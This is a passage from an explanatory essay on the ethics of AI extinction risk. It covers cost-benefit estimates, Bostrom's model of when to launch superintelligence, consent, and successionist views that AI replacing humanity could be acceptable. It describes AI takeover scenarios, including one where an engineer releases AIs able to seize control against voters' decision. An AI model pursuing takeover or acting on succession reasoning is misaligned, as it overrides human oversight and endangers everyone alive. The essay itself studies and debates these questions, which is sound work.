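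Other explanations for the shift would not justify it. The turmoil on OpenAI's board made the struggle for power vivid, and American politics has become more tribal. More people with no interest in the very distant future now work on AI safety, and many of them find concentrated power a more believable danger than extinction, which gives longtermists an incentive to emphasise concentrated power. Hutchinson now gives non-extinction risks somewhat more priority than she used to, but worries that she is partly following the crowd.

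In the comments, Ben Millwood questions whether extinction is as special as she thinks. Like Thorstad, he notes that preventing it matters in the long run only if the risk later falls and stays low. Most people who expect this think humanity will spread through space, but if distance protects people from disaster, it may also protect their ideas and institutions, including bad ones.

MacAskill goes further in his own comment, giving a less than 1 per cent chance that something this century will prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars. He gives a more than 50 per cent chance that something will meaningfully change the long-term value of that civilisation, though he would lower this figure somewhat for cluelessness. The first figure is so low partly because he thinks an AI that took over would settle space itself and would probably leave some humans alive. Tristan Katz replies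 that there are compelling arguments that a takeover would most likely cause extinction. Even if Katz is right, MacAskill's first figure would barely change, because the AI would still spread, so on MacAskill's view alignment research is about who guides the future.

He also describes a survey he ran at a meeting on existential security in February 2026, which asked where respondents would send one more talented person. Among nine causes, they ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and they may not have been typical. MacAskill estimates that AI safety still gets ten to a hundred times as much money and skilled labour from this community as the prevention of AI-enabled power grabs, so someone could think misaligned AI the greater threat and still advise the next recruit to work on preventing power grabs.

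## Arguments from the interests and rights of people alive today

Preventing extinction would save about eight billion people, even if future generations are not counted. An argument based only on people alive today avoids disputes about digital minds and the next billion years, and it can persuade voters who have never thought about either. But the loss is much smaller when trillions of future lives are excluded, so the potential benefits of superintelligence to people alive today matter more in comparison. All of them will eventually die without it, and an aligned superintelligence might be able to prevent that.

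### What a government should pay

American agencies decide whether a road-safety rule is worth its cost by putting a price on small reductions in the risk of death. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to events that would kill at least five billion people. They take most of their probabilities from Ord: over the next century, 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event is about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. Such an event would kill at least five in nine people, so an American's chance of dying in one over the next ten years is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

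They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money would go toward protection against pandemics, such as prototype vaccines and monitoring waste water for new germs, and up to $10 billion would go toward AI safety and governance. They assume the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

The price comes from what people will pay for a little more safety, or how much extra they want for a dangerous job. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. That is the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses. The package lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 percentage points, and Shulman and Thornley discount the benefit by 7 per cent a year as if all of it came at the end of the decade:

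330 million × 0.00055 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth buying even for a government that cares about nobody else. These figures are deliberately cautious. If the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which they think more likely, and the government uses its usual figure of $11.8 million per life saved and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

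The least certain number is the cut in risk. The estimate assumes that, across a thousand worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That is easier to believe of vaccines than of alignment research, whose effect on the risk nobody knows. Ord's 10 per cent for AI also includes futures in which an AI takes control but lets people live, which would not kill five billion. But the AI measures cost so little that neither problem matters much. At the cautious prices, $10 billion is well spent if it has a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe.

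Being worth the money is a low standard, though. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save five million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, while bed nets save a life for about $5,000. The AI measures alone would be more cost-effective than bed nets if they cut the risk by more than 0.04 points. The argument is even weaker for an individual choosing a career. If only living people count, the malaria doctor would save less than one life in expectation by moving to AI safety, so she would no longer have a case for leaving her 500 patients.

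Shulman and Thornley think it is an advantage that their argument justifies only limited sacrifices. If the absence of future people would be an overwhelming loss, a government should accept almost any hardship for a slightly better chance of avoiding it. That would mean cutting pensions and medical care, paying scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous research, and keeping colonies of people permanently underground, ready to rebuild civilisation. No democratic government could do this and keep its citizens' support.

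They also argue that a government relying only on cost-benefit analysis would get nearly all of the safety, because each precaution reduces the benefit of the others. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered germ escapes and infects over a thousand people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but halving the second after the first removes only a quarter of a point. Refuges are an exception, since they would save few people alive today but might save humanity. Voters may be willing to pay for refuges out of concern for the future, and $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

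This argument is convincing for pandemics, but less so for AI if MIRI is right that only a worldwide halt would work. A halt would cost living people far more than $10 billion, including the value of any cures that superintelligence might have found for them.

### Bostrom's surgical patient

In a February 2026 paper, Bostrom considered whether that loss is worth bearing. In 2003 he had put safety far ahead of speed for the sake of future generations, but now he asked what people alive today should want for themselves. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. He prefers this to the critics' frequent comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because people who give up superintelligence, unlike a player who puts the gun down, go on dying at a rate of 170,000 a day.

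His first model has two options, launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

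(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent.

The threshold is so high because the good outcome is worth 35 times what people stand to lose. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent, or to 67 per cent if life afterwards were also twice as good.

"Never" is an easy option to beat, however, and the practical question is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the remaining risk. The gain from waiting a little longer equals the cost when the remaining risk is

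*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

People should launch at once if the risk is below *p**, and otherwise wait until it has fallen to that level. When safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, *p** is about 19 per cent, and when it removes half, *p** is about 3 per cent. When it removes only 1 per cent, *p** is 69 per cent, because people would die of old age before waiting did them much good. Delays are also short when progress is very fast, because the danger is soon gone. Long delays come at rates of progress in between.

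In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people should accept a higher risk. Humanity does not grow old, so it can wait much longer than any of its members. Worryingly, Binder also found that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk, since they could encourage selfish developers to go ahead with deployment.

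Bostrom then makes his model more realistic. The table gives the best delay for several starting risks and speeds of safety progress. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above.

| Assumption added | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | none | 14.3 years |
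| Future years count 3% less each year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life is twice as good after a success | none | 6.7 years | none | 27.1 years |
| People dislike gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting makes the biggest difference. At 3 per cent a year, an expectation of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, and an expectation of 40 years is worth about 18. Launching now is then better than never launching only if the risk of killing everyone is below 44 per cent, down from 97 per cent without discounting. Assuming a better life after the launch raises this threshold. The last row allows for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. Even with every adjustment, the launch in the second column still carries about a 21 per cent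 chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom concludes that developers should be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", building artificial general intelligence quickly and then pausing before they launch it. He expects safety research to go fastest once a dangerous system exists and researchers can study it directly. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for another year, after which it falls more slowly. If launching today would carry a 50 per cent risk, the best pause after the system arrives is 1.3 years. If people can also choose how quickly to build it, and the starting risk is 20 per cent, they do best to build it immediately instead of taking five years, and then pause for 1.3 years.

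This advice depends on the burst of safety progress at the end, and Bostrom chose the rates of progress for illustration. It also requires someone able to stop at the right moment. He most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up, but he notes that current leads are only a few months long. That is much shorter than most of the pauses he calculates for high-risk systems.

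Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. It leaves out future people, and a pause could go wrong in ways his models leave out. It might come too early, push the work into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. The 97 per cent figure is the risk at which life expectancy breaks even. He does not present it as an acceptable risk, although the heading of his list of thresholds, "Acceptable AI-risk", could suggest otherwise.

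### Objections to the calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction to people alive today a "deniability clause". He argues that it lets Bostrom tell critics he was only working out what one moral view implies, while policymakers remember the example of the surgical patient and hurry to develop superintelligence. Bostrom has answered such complaints by noting that several of his earlier papers took the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments make decisions. He thinks a sensible overall position may give some weight to both views, so it is useful to study them one at a time.

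That is a fair defence of writing the paper, but it means that nobody should act on the result before adding the other considerations. Giving even a little weight to one of them changes the result a great deal. In the first case in the table, the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and the best delay for purely self-interested people is eight months. If they would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait nearly 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

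People alive today want more than a long and pleasant life. Häggström suspects that, in return for living to 1,000, the average person would accept well under a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents', and he expects the two to roughly cancel. This works for the wish that one's relatives live a long time, but not for the wish that the world carry on after one's death, which has no opposing wish to offset it. If Scheffler is right that people's projects depend on successors, that wish is one of the interests of existing people, and a person-affecting calculation ought to include it.

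Most versions of the model also assume that only superintelligence will extend life very much. Ordinary medicine, or AI systems too limited to take over the world, might slow ageing first. Bostrom accepts that this would change the answer. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to delay superintelligence by 50 years, since most of them would live to see it. But he treats this scenario as a variation and doesn't estimate how likely it is. When critics suggested freezing the dying until medicine improves, he replied that the technology may already work but hardly anyone uses it.

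The analysis also treats a failed launch only as death, which leaves out futures worse than extinction. In those futures, a long life would be part of the harm.

Perhaps the most revealing objection starts from one of Bostrom's footnotes, which says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. His arithmetic therefore treats a launch with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone the same as one that is certain to kill a randomly chosen fifth of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would let a company do the second. Yet somebody who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it, because the survivors could carry on. Bostrom replies that killing random people may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results are equally good, and that a lottery would leave people extremely unequal.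 He may well be right about both, but then something besides years of life matters. A developer who launches a dangerous system is also doing more than allowing progress to continue.

### Risk without consent

Häggström (2025) opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* with an imagined taxi ride. You are in the back with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5 and, unlike the driver, had not asked the people he would be putting at risk.

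OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and stronger models, and none has taken over the world. Releasing them may still have been wrong, just as a driver can be reckless without crashing. Whether it was wrong depends on how large the risk was and who had agreed to it.

The example is a little unfair to the developers, since five minutes is a trivial benefit. If you were having a heart attack and the hospital were on the other side, you might reasonably want the driver to jump. He should still ask your relatives, and if there were strangers in the way, your need would not entitle him to risk their lives. A large benefit can make it rational to accept a risk for yourself, but it doesn't give anyone permission to impose that risk on other people. Similarly, the surgeon may not operate on Bostrom's patient if she refuses, even if the operation could multiply her life expectancy by 30.

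People cannot have a right against every risk, however, or nobody could drive a car. Häggström would not object to a release with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. He is uneasy at one in a million, because the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which is a lot to accept for a single product. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI, and puts his own at 2 per cent. But if each new model carried that risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

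Most people think driving is permissible because the risk to any one pedestrian is tiny, nearly everyone benefits from cars, and drivers follow rules that voters can change. By contrast, Häggström judges the risk from the present course of AI development to be well into double-digit percentages. The companies cannot claim to be unaware of it, since Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put it at 10 to 25 per cent in 2023. They might reply that a more careless rival would build superintelligence anyway. If so, a careful developer that built it first would make everyone safer, and people might agree to that. But DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI. Häggström thinks this history explains the race but does not excuse it.

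It is hard to say what consent would involve. In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment. If each of eight billion people could veto a technology, nobody could introduce one that affected everyone, and Häggström agrees that this would have prevented most of the progress that made people rich. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström suggests that one should ask at least for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent.

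A majority vote protects individuals less than the rights argument seemed to imply. If I have a right that you not gamble with my life, it is not obvious that 51 per cent of my neighbours can waive it for me. Children, who have the most years to lose, cannot vote, and an American election would leave out about 96 per cent of humanity. Still, people let elected governments impose some risks on those who voted against them, such as the risks from nuclear power stations. A vote would also give people far more say than they have now, when a few companies decide.

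### The cost of delay

Bostrom's supporters can answer that waiting for a vote also leads to deaths, and that the dying never consented to a ban. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in each year of delay, and superintelligence might have saved some of them.

Whether a year's delay is worth the deaths that occur during it depends on how much the year's work reduces the risk. If the risk is 20 per cent and the work removes a tenth of it, waiting saves 160 million lives in expectation, so people should wait. If the work removes only a hundredth, waiting saves 16 million, fewer than die during the year. Bostrom's model favours a shorter delay because it uses a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, or 200 million deaths. The real rate is about 0.8 per cent. Fewer than one person in 40 dies each year, even though people have an average of 40 years left, because most are fairly young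 and will die decades from now. With the real death rate, the model's best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to about ten years.

These calculations still add up lives, and someone who believes in rights will say that the two groups of deaths are different in kind. A company that launches a superintelligence that kills a woman's granddaughter has killed the granddaughter, but a government that bans superintelligence has not killed the 80-year-old grandmother who dies of cancer. The grandmother's need is a strong reason to look for cures, but it doesn't entitle her to have other people's lives put at risk, just as it wouldn't entitle her to a stranger's kidney.

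A defender of the launch has a better argument if the launch really is in everyone's interest. With a 20 per cent risk of death and an 80 per cent chance of 1,400 more years of life, even a child with 70 years ahead of her gains more than a thousand years in expectation. By Scanlon's test, it is hard to see how the child could reasonably reject a principle that is so good for her.

But the child can reject launching now, because she would do better to wait. In Bostrom's formula, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects ten more years of life should want the launch immediately, while someone who expects 70 should want to wait more than five years, until the risk is down to about 11 per cent. Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks people who give extra weight to the worst off should lean towards an earlier date, since the old and the sick have less to lose. Others will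 think the child's claim to reach adulthood comes first. A company that launches the system makes the choice for both sides, and may have its own reasons for preferring an early date.

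## Whether AI successors would make up for the loss of humanity

An AI that killed everyone would wrong the people alive at the time, whatever happened afterwards. But most of the minds in Bostrom's enormous estimates do not exist yet, and an AI that wiped out humanity might go on to settle space itself, as MacAskill expects. If total wellbeing or the survival of intelligence is what matters, the AI's civilisation might provide it.

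Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe allows for AI successors to make up for the loss of humanity, because it covers intelligent life that began on Earth, and an AI made by people could qualify. If it did, human extinction would be an existential catastrophe only if the AI's civilisation fell permanently and drastically short of a good future. According to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Bostrom's former institute sometimes wrote "x-risk" for threats to intelligent life from Earth and "hx-risk" for threats to humans in particular. If humans died out and blissful AIs survived, only the hx-risk would have come true.

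Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that some of them met in New York in September 2025 for an invitation-only symposium on building a "Worthy Successor". When Brad Carson, a former congressman, said that AI should be a tool for human flourishing, the organiser told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed. Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) suggests that such views may spread because they relieve the distress of thinking about AI risk, though this wouldn't show that the views are wrong.

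### What alignment is worth

Total utilitarians count everyone's wellbeing equally, whatever kind of being has it. If an unaligned AI enjoyed making paperclips as much as a collector enjoys buying a luxury watch, its enjoyment would count just as much, even if the paperclips were worthless. Trillions of such AIs could together have a great deal of wellbeing while pursuing goals that no human shares. A total utilitarian therefore has reason to care about alignment only if it leads to more wellbeing, either because aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious or because they are more likely to create happy beings.

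There is not much reason to expect aligned and unaligned AIs to differ in whether they are conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. This suggests that consciousness evolved more than once and is not a rare accident. Several leading theories also attribute consciousness to the way a brain processes information, and a computer might process information in the same way. If these theories are right, aligned and unaligned AIs of similar design will probably either both be conscious or both lack consciousness. People who picture superintelligence as a bare optimiser, with no use for joy or curiosity, find this unconvincing and expect an unaligned AI to fill space with machinery that feels nothing.

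The idea that aligned AIs would create more happy beings is more plausible, because some people want a universe full of happy minds and an aligned AI would help them. But few people want this. Birth rates are falling, and when humans breed conscious creatures in huge numbers, it is mostly for food. Most people would also rather keep a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of contented AIs. If a few billion people used aligned AI mainly to make themselves rich, the result might contain less wellbeing than a vast population of unaligned AIs living modestly. And since AIs learn from human writing, unaligned ones might pick up some utilitarian ideas.

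Even a small minority could matter a great deal, though. Someone who sets out to create happiness will probably produce far more of it with a given amount of computing power than making and buying things would produce as a by-product. Suppose there are a million possible moral outlooks, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours. If people stay in control and give each of their outlooks an equal share of the future, yours gets a thousandth. If unaligned AIs hold a thousand outlooks drawn at random from the million and divide the future the same way, yours has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being among them, so its expected share is a millionth.

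Treating AI values as a random draw is too pessimistic for AIs trained on human text, but nobody knows by how much. Our own descendants' values may also differ from ours. Utilitarianism hardly existed five hundred years ago and may be just as rare five hundred years from now. Still, future people will have bodies, childhoods and friends, so their values will probably be closer to ours than an AI's.

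The disagreement matters more for whether preventing a takeover is good at all than for how large the stakes are. Let *a* be the value of the AIs' future as a fraction of the value of humanity's. Preventing human extinction by AI is then worth 1 − *a* times what it would be worth if nothing came after us. In Bostrom's example, reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸ saves a hundred million lives in expectation. The same reduction is worth a million lives if *a* is 0.99, and does as much harm as losing a million lives if *a* is 1.01. A total utilitarian who cannot tell whether *a* is above or below 1 therefore cannot tell whether alignment work is good or bad.

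Someone who thinks AI successors could make up for the loss of humanity still has a reason to support preventing that loss. People who stay in control can build successors later if it turns out that AIs are conscious and live well, but nobody can bring humanity back. This option is valuable only if the people in charge would eventually use it wisely, so someone who expects them to spend everything on their own comfort will see less point in waiting.

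People who are attached to the human species have a much simpler reason to want alignment. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, so an AI that shared human preferences would presumably keep people alive, and the species with them. Those attached to the species might also accept a century's delay to a cure for ageing, during which billions would die, to cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Critics call this attachment speciesism, because it favours humans over equally conscious beings on the basis of species. Those who think, like Frick, that humanity is valuable for its own sake will answer that they are protecting something besides the interests of its members.

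Alignment is just as clearly valuable to someone who cares only about people alive today, but those people might miss out on wealth and longer lives if AI is delayed. The economist Charles Jones has modelled this trade-off. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, the wealth AI might bring could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra income falls quickly enough, there is a limit to how much money can improve anyone's life, and even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives can make large risks acceptable again, because people can weigh the years they might gain directly against the years they might lose.

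### The charge against utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks total utilitarianism has become dangerous. In AI Frontiers in September 2026, he argued that many people who shape AI development lean towards it, and that some of them might risk human extinction for a universe full of happy AIs.

The argument builds on the utility monster, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick invented in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gets so much pleasure from everything it consumes that giving it everything and people nothing would maximise wellbeing. AIs might be like this if they are cheap to run and can feel more pleasure than humans. Shulman and Bostrom have called such AIs "super-beneficiaries" and discussed a compromise in which they get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get the rest. Hendrycks compares the humans' share to a terrarium,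 though it would be a large one. If 10²² star systems are within reach, 0.01 per cent of them is more than a hundred million for every person alive. His stronger point is that utilitarians might not be able to arrange the compromise and would choose the AIs over humans if they had to choose.

Hendrycks's evidence about what people in the industry believe is suggestive at best. He cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates from his own impressions that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally better than we are, and another 5 per cent because AI will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists jobs, friendships and marriages that connect senior staff at Anthropic with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and act on them. These ties show that the staff know utilitarian ideas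 well, but not which conclusions they accept, and he concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

Two of his quotations are more direct. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, wants people to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely to get moral questions right. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI one. But *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares AI rule with rule by one person or a small group who used AI to seize power, not with democracy, and it calls AI takeover a serious risk.

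The most direct endorsements of succession that Hendrycks quotes come from people who care more about intelligence than about happiness. Rich Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn, said that if humans were holding the universe back, their extinction "would be OK". Hendrycks calls people with such views accelerationists. He thinks utilitarians are the greater danger because they seem to be more common among the industry's leaders and because appealing to compassion persuades more people than praising evolution does.

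In his most worrying scenario, nobody wants people to die. Voters decide to keep humans in charge of AI permanently. An engineer believes that this will deprive the universe of an immense amount of happiness, so she releases AIs that have utilitarian values and are able to take over. If she thinks their future would be a hundred times as good as humanity's, releasing them has the higher expected value even with a 98 per cent chance that it leaves nothing of value behind, since 0.02 × 100 = 2, twice the value of humanity's future. Many utilitarians would tell her that people who break rules for the greater good usually misjudge it. That is good advice, but it would stop her only if she doubted her own estimates.

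### The reply from effective altruists

In an online discussion of the article, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, one commenter objected that effective altruists are almost obsessed with preventing human extinction and are not generally happy to see AIs replace people. A utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs might feel nothing, or might suffer. The commenter also complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its implications, just as slave owners would have disliked its implications for them.

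The most important reply in the discussion is that successionism gives nobody a reason to build superintelligence carelessly. An unaligned AI would pursue whatever goals its training happened to produce, and would optimise neither human wellbeing nor its own. Anyone who wants a universe of flourishing AIs therefore has to solve alignment first. Another commenter disputed this, pointing out that an AI might kill everyone and still be very good at making itself happy. That is possible, but happiness is only one of many goals an AI might end up with. (How likely training is to go wrong is a separate question.)

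This is a good answer to someone who thinks any superintelligence would be a worthy heir, but it doesn't address Hendrycks's scenario, in which a utilitarian engineer gives the AI utilitarian values. The AI is then aligned, at least with its engineer, and humanity may still lose everything. To rule this out, effective altruists would need a commitment to human survival, or to other people's consent, that they would keep even when their calculations favoured breaking it.

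It is unclear how many people in AI safety and effective altruism endorse being replaced by AI. Panickssery (2025, *Why I am not a successionist*) believes that a large fraction of people in AI safety do, if the AI is sufficiently advanced and aligned. The commenter who called effective altruists obsessed with preventing extinction has the opposite impression, and nobody in that discussion offers a count.

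### What a successor would need

Prioritarians, who give more weight to benefits to the worst off, have trouble objecting to happy successors, as utilitarians do. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, supposes that the resources needed for one happy human could instead support ten AIs, each with a hundred times as much wellbeing. Replacing the human with these AIs raises both total and average wellbeing. Prioritarians would also count it as an improvement, because ten very happy beings still add more value than one fairly happy one. The same holds for each further replacement, so on these views the best world has no humans left.

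Hong finds that only strong person-affecting views avoid this result, because on those views one world is better than another only if it is better for somebody who exists in both. But even these views imply only that the two worlds can't be ranked, which is no reason to prefer the one with people in it. Hong proposes counting the wellbeing of groups as well as individuals, and giving more weight to groups that have less. Completely replacing humanity is then a loss, because it leaves one group with no wellbeing.

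However, the loss may be very small. Suppose, for illustration, that each group adds the square root of its total wellbeing to the value of the world. With Hong's figures, the best division gives humans about a thousandth of the resources, and a world with no humans is only 0.05 per cent worse than that.

Hong assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs are that happy, but this would be hard to establish. AIs that were not conscious might finish every science and leave nobody who understood the results. Conscious AIs might still be miserable, like the workers Sotala and Gloor describe. A happy AI might have bad values and turn galaxies into something nobody would enjoy. People who expect AIs to be like our children are often hopeful about this, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that they could just as well turn out like our corporations. He imagines an automated PepsiCo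 spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit.

For anyone who values particular human projects, a successor would also have to inherit those projects. Science is the easiest to inherit. In Knutzen's relay race, an AI that learned physics from us and took it further would be running the next leg, whereas aliens who had worked physics out for themselves would not. A culture is harder to pass on. An AI that had read every play in English would keep the theatre alive only if it or somebody else wanted to put on plays. An AI could not continue a family line in the ordinary sense, though some people might come to regard one as their descendant.

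Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. But if a virus or climate change were about to cause human extinction, they think it might be useful to have a successor that could pass on what was valuable about us. Panickssery agrees that trying to create a worthy AI successor would make sense if extinction were nearly inevitable. But a successor would be poor insurance against an unaligned superintelligence, which could take the successor's computers for its own use.

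### Peaceful succession and violent replacement

Eight billion people want to live, and killing them would wrong them even if happy successors took their place. Peaceful succession could avoid this wrong. For instance, people might choose to raise AIs instead of children, and die of old age knowing that their heirs would remember them. Total utilitarianism gives little weight to the difference between killing everyone and replacing them peacefully. On this view, the deaths of everyone now alive would be a terrible loss, but a tiny one next to 10³⁴ years of future life, so slightly better successors could make up for it.

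Even a total utilitarian should be suspicious of successors that take over by force. An AI that kills billions of people to achieve its goals has shown that it cares little about other minds, and it may treat the beings it creates later no better. A forced takeover also leaves nobody able to notice a mistake. If people handed over control gradually, they could stop on finding that their successors felt nothing.

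Succession can also be peaceful even when those being replaced did not choose it. Panickssery imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very intelligent and morally good, then painlessly sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She contrasts this with the way humans evolved from apes. In both cases a more intelligent species takes over, but only the humans are descended from their predecessors. If the llamas' takeover seems to be a real loss for the chimpanzees, it remains one even though the llamas are good and use no violence.

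What happens in this story is wrong partly because the chimpanzees never agreed to it. If they had agreed, anyone who still objected would have to care about descent itself. A human parent who cares about her own grandchildren does so whether or not someone else's would be happier.

### Concern that depends on connection

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, tries to turn this kind of partiality into a general theory. To evaluate an outcome, an agent multiplies each being's wellbeing, *w*, by its connectedness to the agent, *c*, and adds up the results:

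*S* = Σ *c*ᵢ*w*ᵢ.

Setting *c* to 1 for yourself and 0 for everyone else gives egoism, and setting it to the same value for everyone gives utilitarianism. Hendrycks wants something in between. He treats a person's identity as a pattern of pieces of information, such as memories, values and relationships, and other people are connected to you if they share some of those pieces. Credit for each piece is split equally among everyone who has it. A memory that only you and your wife share counts half for each of you, while your knowledge of English, which you share with over a billion people, gives almost no credit to any one of them.

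A community can use the same formula, with its own history and institutions as the pattern. Suppose that it has *N* members and that somebody proposes adding *M* AIs, which carry only generic pieces of the pattern, such as its language. Let *g* be the fraction of the pattern that is generic. However many AIs there are, their combined connectedness cannot exceed *g*. They also take part of the credit for the generic pieces from the existing members, so the change in value is about

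*M*/(*N* + *M*) × *g* × (*w*_new − *w*_old).

If the AIs are less happy than the people, creating them makes things worse. This is true even of a hundred trillion AIs with lives barely worth living, so the community avoids Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

But successionists usually hope for AIs that are much happier than people, and for such AIs the same expression is positive. In a complete replacement, the community loses everything distinctive and keeps only the generic fraction, so the value goes from *w*_old to *g* × *w*_new. Hendrycks's formula limits how much the number of successors can count but not how much their happiness can, so if *g* is 1 per cent, replacement is an improvement once the AIs are more than a hundred times as happy as the humans were. The utility monster in his own example feels pleasure thousands of times as intense as any human's. He could reply that *g* is zero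 because an alien machine has no connection to us, but AIs trained on human writing would have some connection.

It also has strange results for people. Hendrycks estimates *c* for a typical person, and describes the figures as illustrative:

| Being | Connectedness |
|---|---|
| Oneself | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 |
| Close AI companion, if sentient | 0.070 |
| Each parent | 0.026 |
| Best friend | 0.020 |
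| All 7.8 billion foreign strangers together | 0.0049 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 |

On these numbers, you count about 900 billion times as much as a foreign stranger. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, gives a figure of 360 billion and objects that one enjoyable meal for himself would then matter more than feeding everyone in India, which follows from either figure. A commenter in the discussion among effective altruists pointed out that the family dog has about three-quarters of the weight of all foreign strangers combined. Hendrycks answers that people have further reasons not to harm strangers, because everyone benefits from norms against cruelty. But those reasons depend on the strangers' usefulness to a peaceful society, not on how much they suffer.

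Splitting the credit creates other problems. Bentham's Bulldog points out that if Bob is being tortured, making a million exact copies of him in the same agony would, on this view, add almost nothing bad, because the copies would divide Bob's share of concern between them. In a world where everyone is miserable, creating more people who are slightly less miserable would count as an improvement. He also objects that you should help your child for the child's sake, not because the child is partly you.

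These problems come from the way Hendrycks measures connection. Someone could care specially about humanity without his formula, as most parents do about their children, but they would still have to decide how far that concern extends. In Hendrycks's theory, connectedness fades as information is lost over time, so people a million years from now count for very little. An eigenist therefore has a reason to stop an AI from killing her family and destroying her society, but she cannot multiply the strength of that reason by Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives. Her view of AI successors would also depend on their history with us. By Hendrycks's figures, an AI that had shared someone's life for forty years would be closer to that person than a best friend. If such AIs outlived humanity, an eigenist would think that something of us had survived.

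## Arguments, experiments and incidents on whether superintelligence would be unaligned

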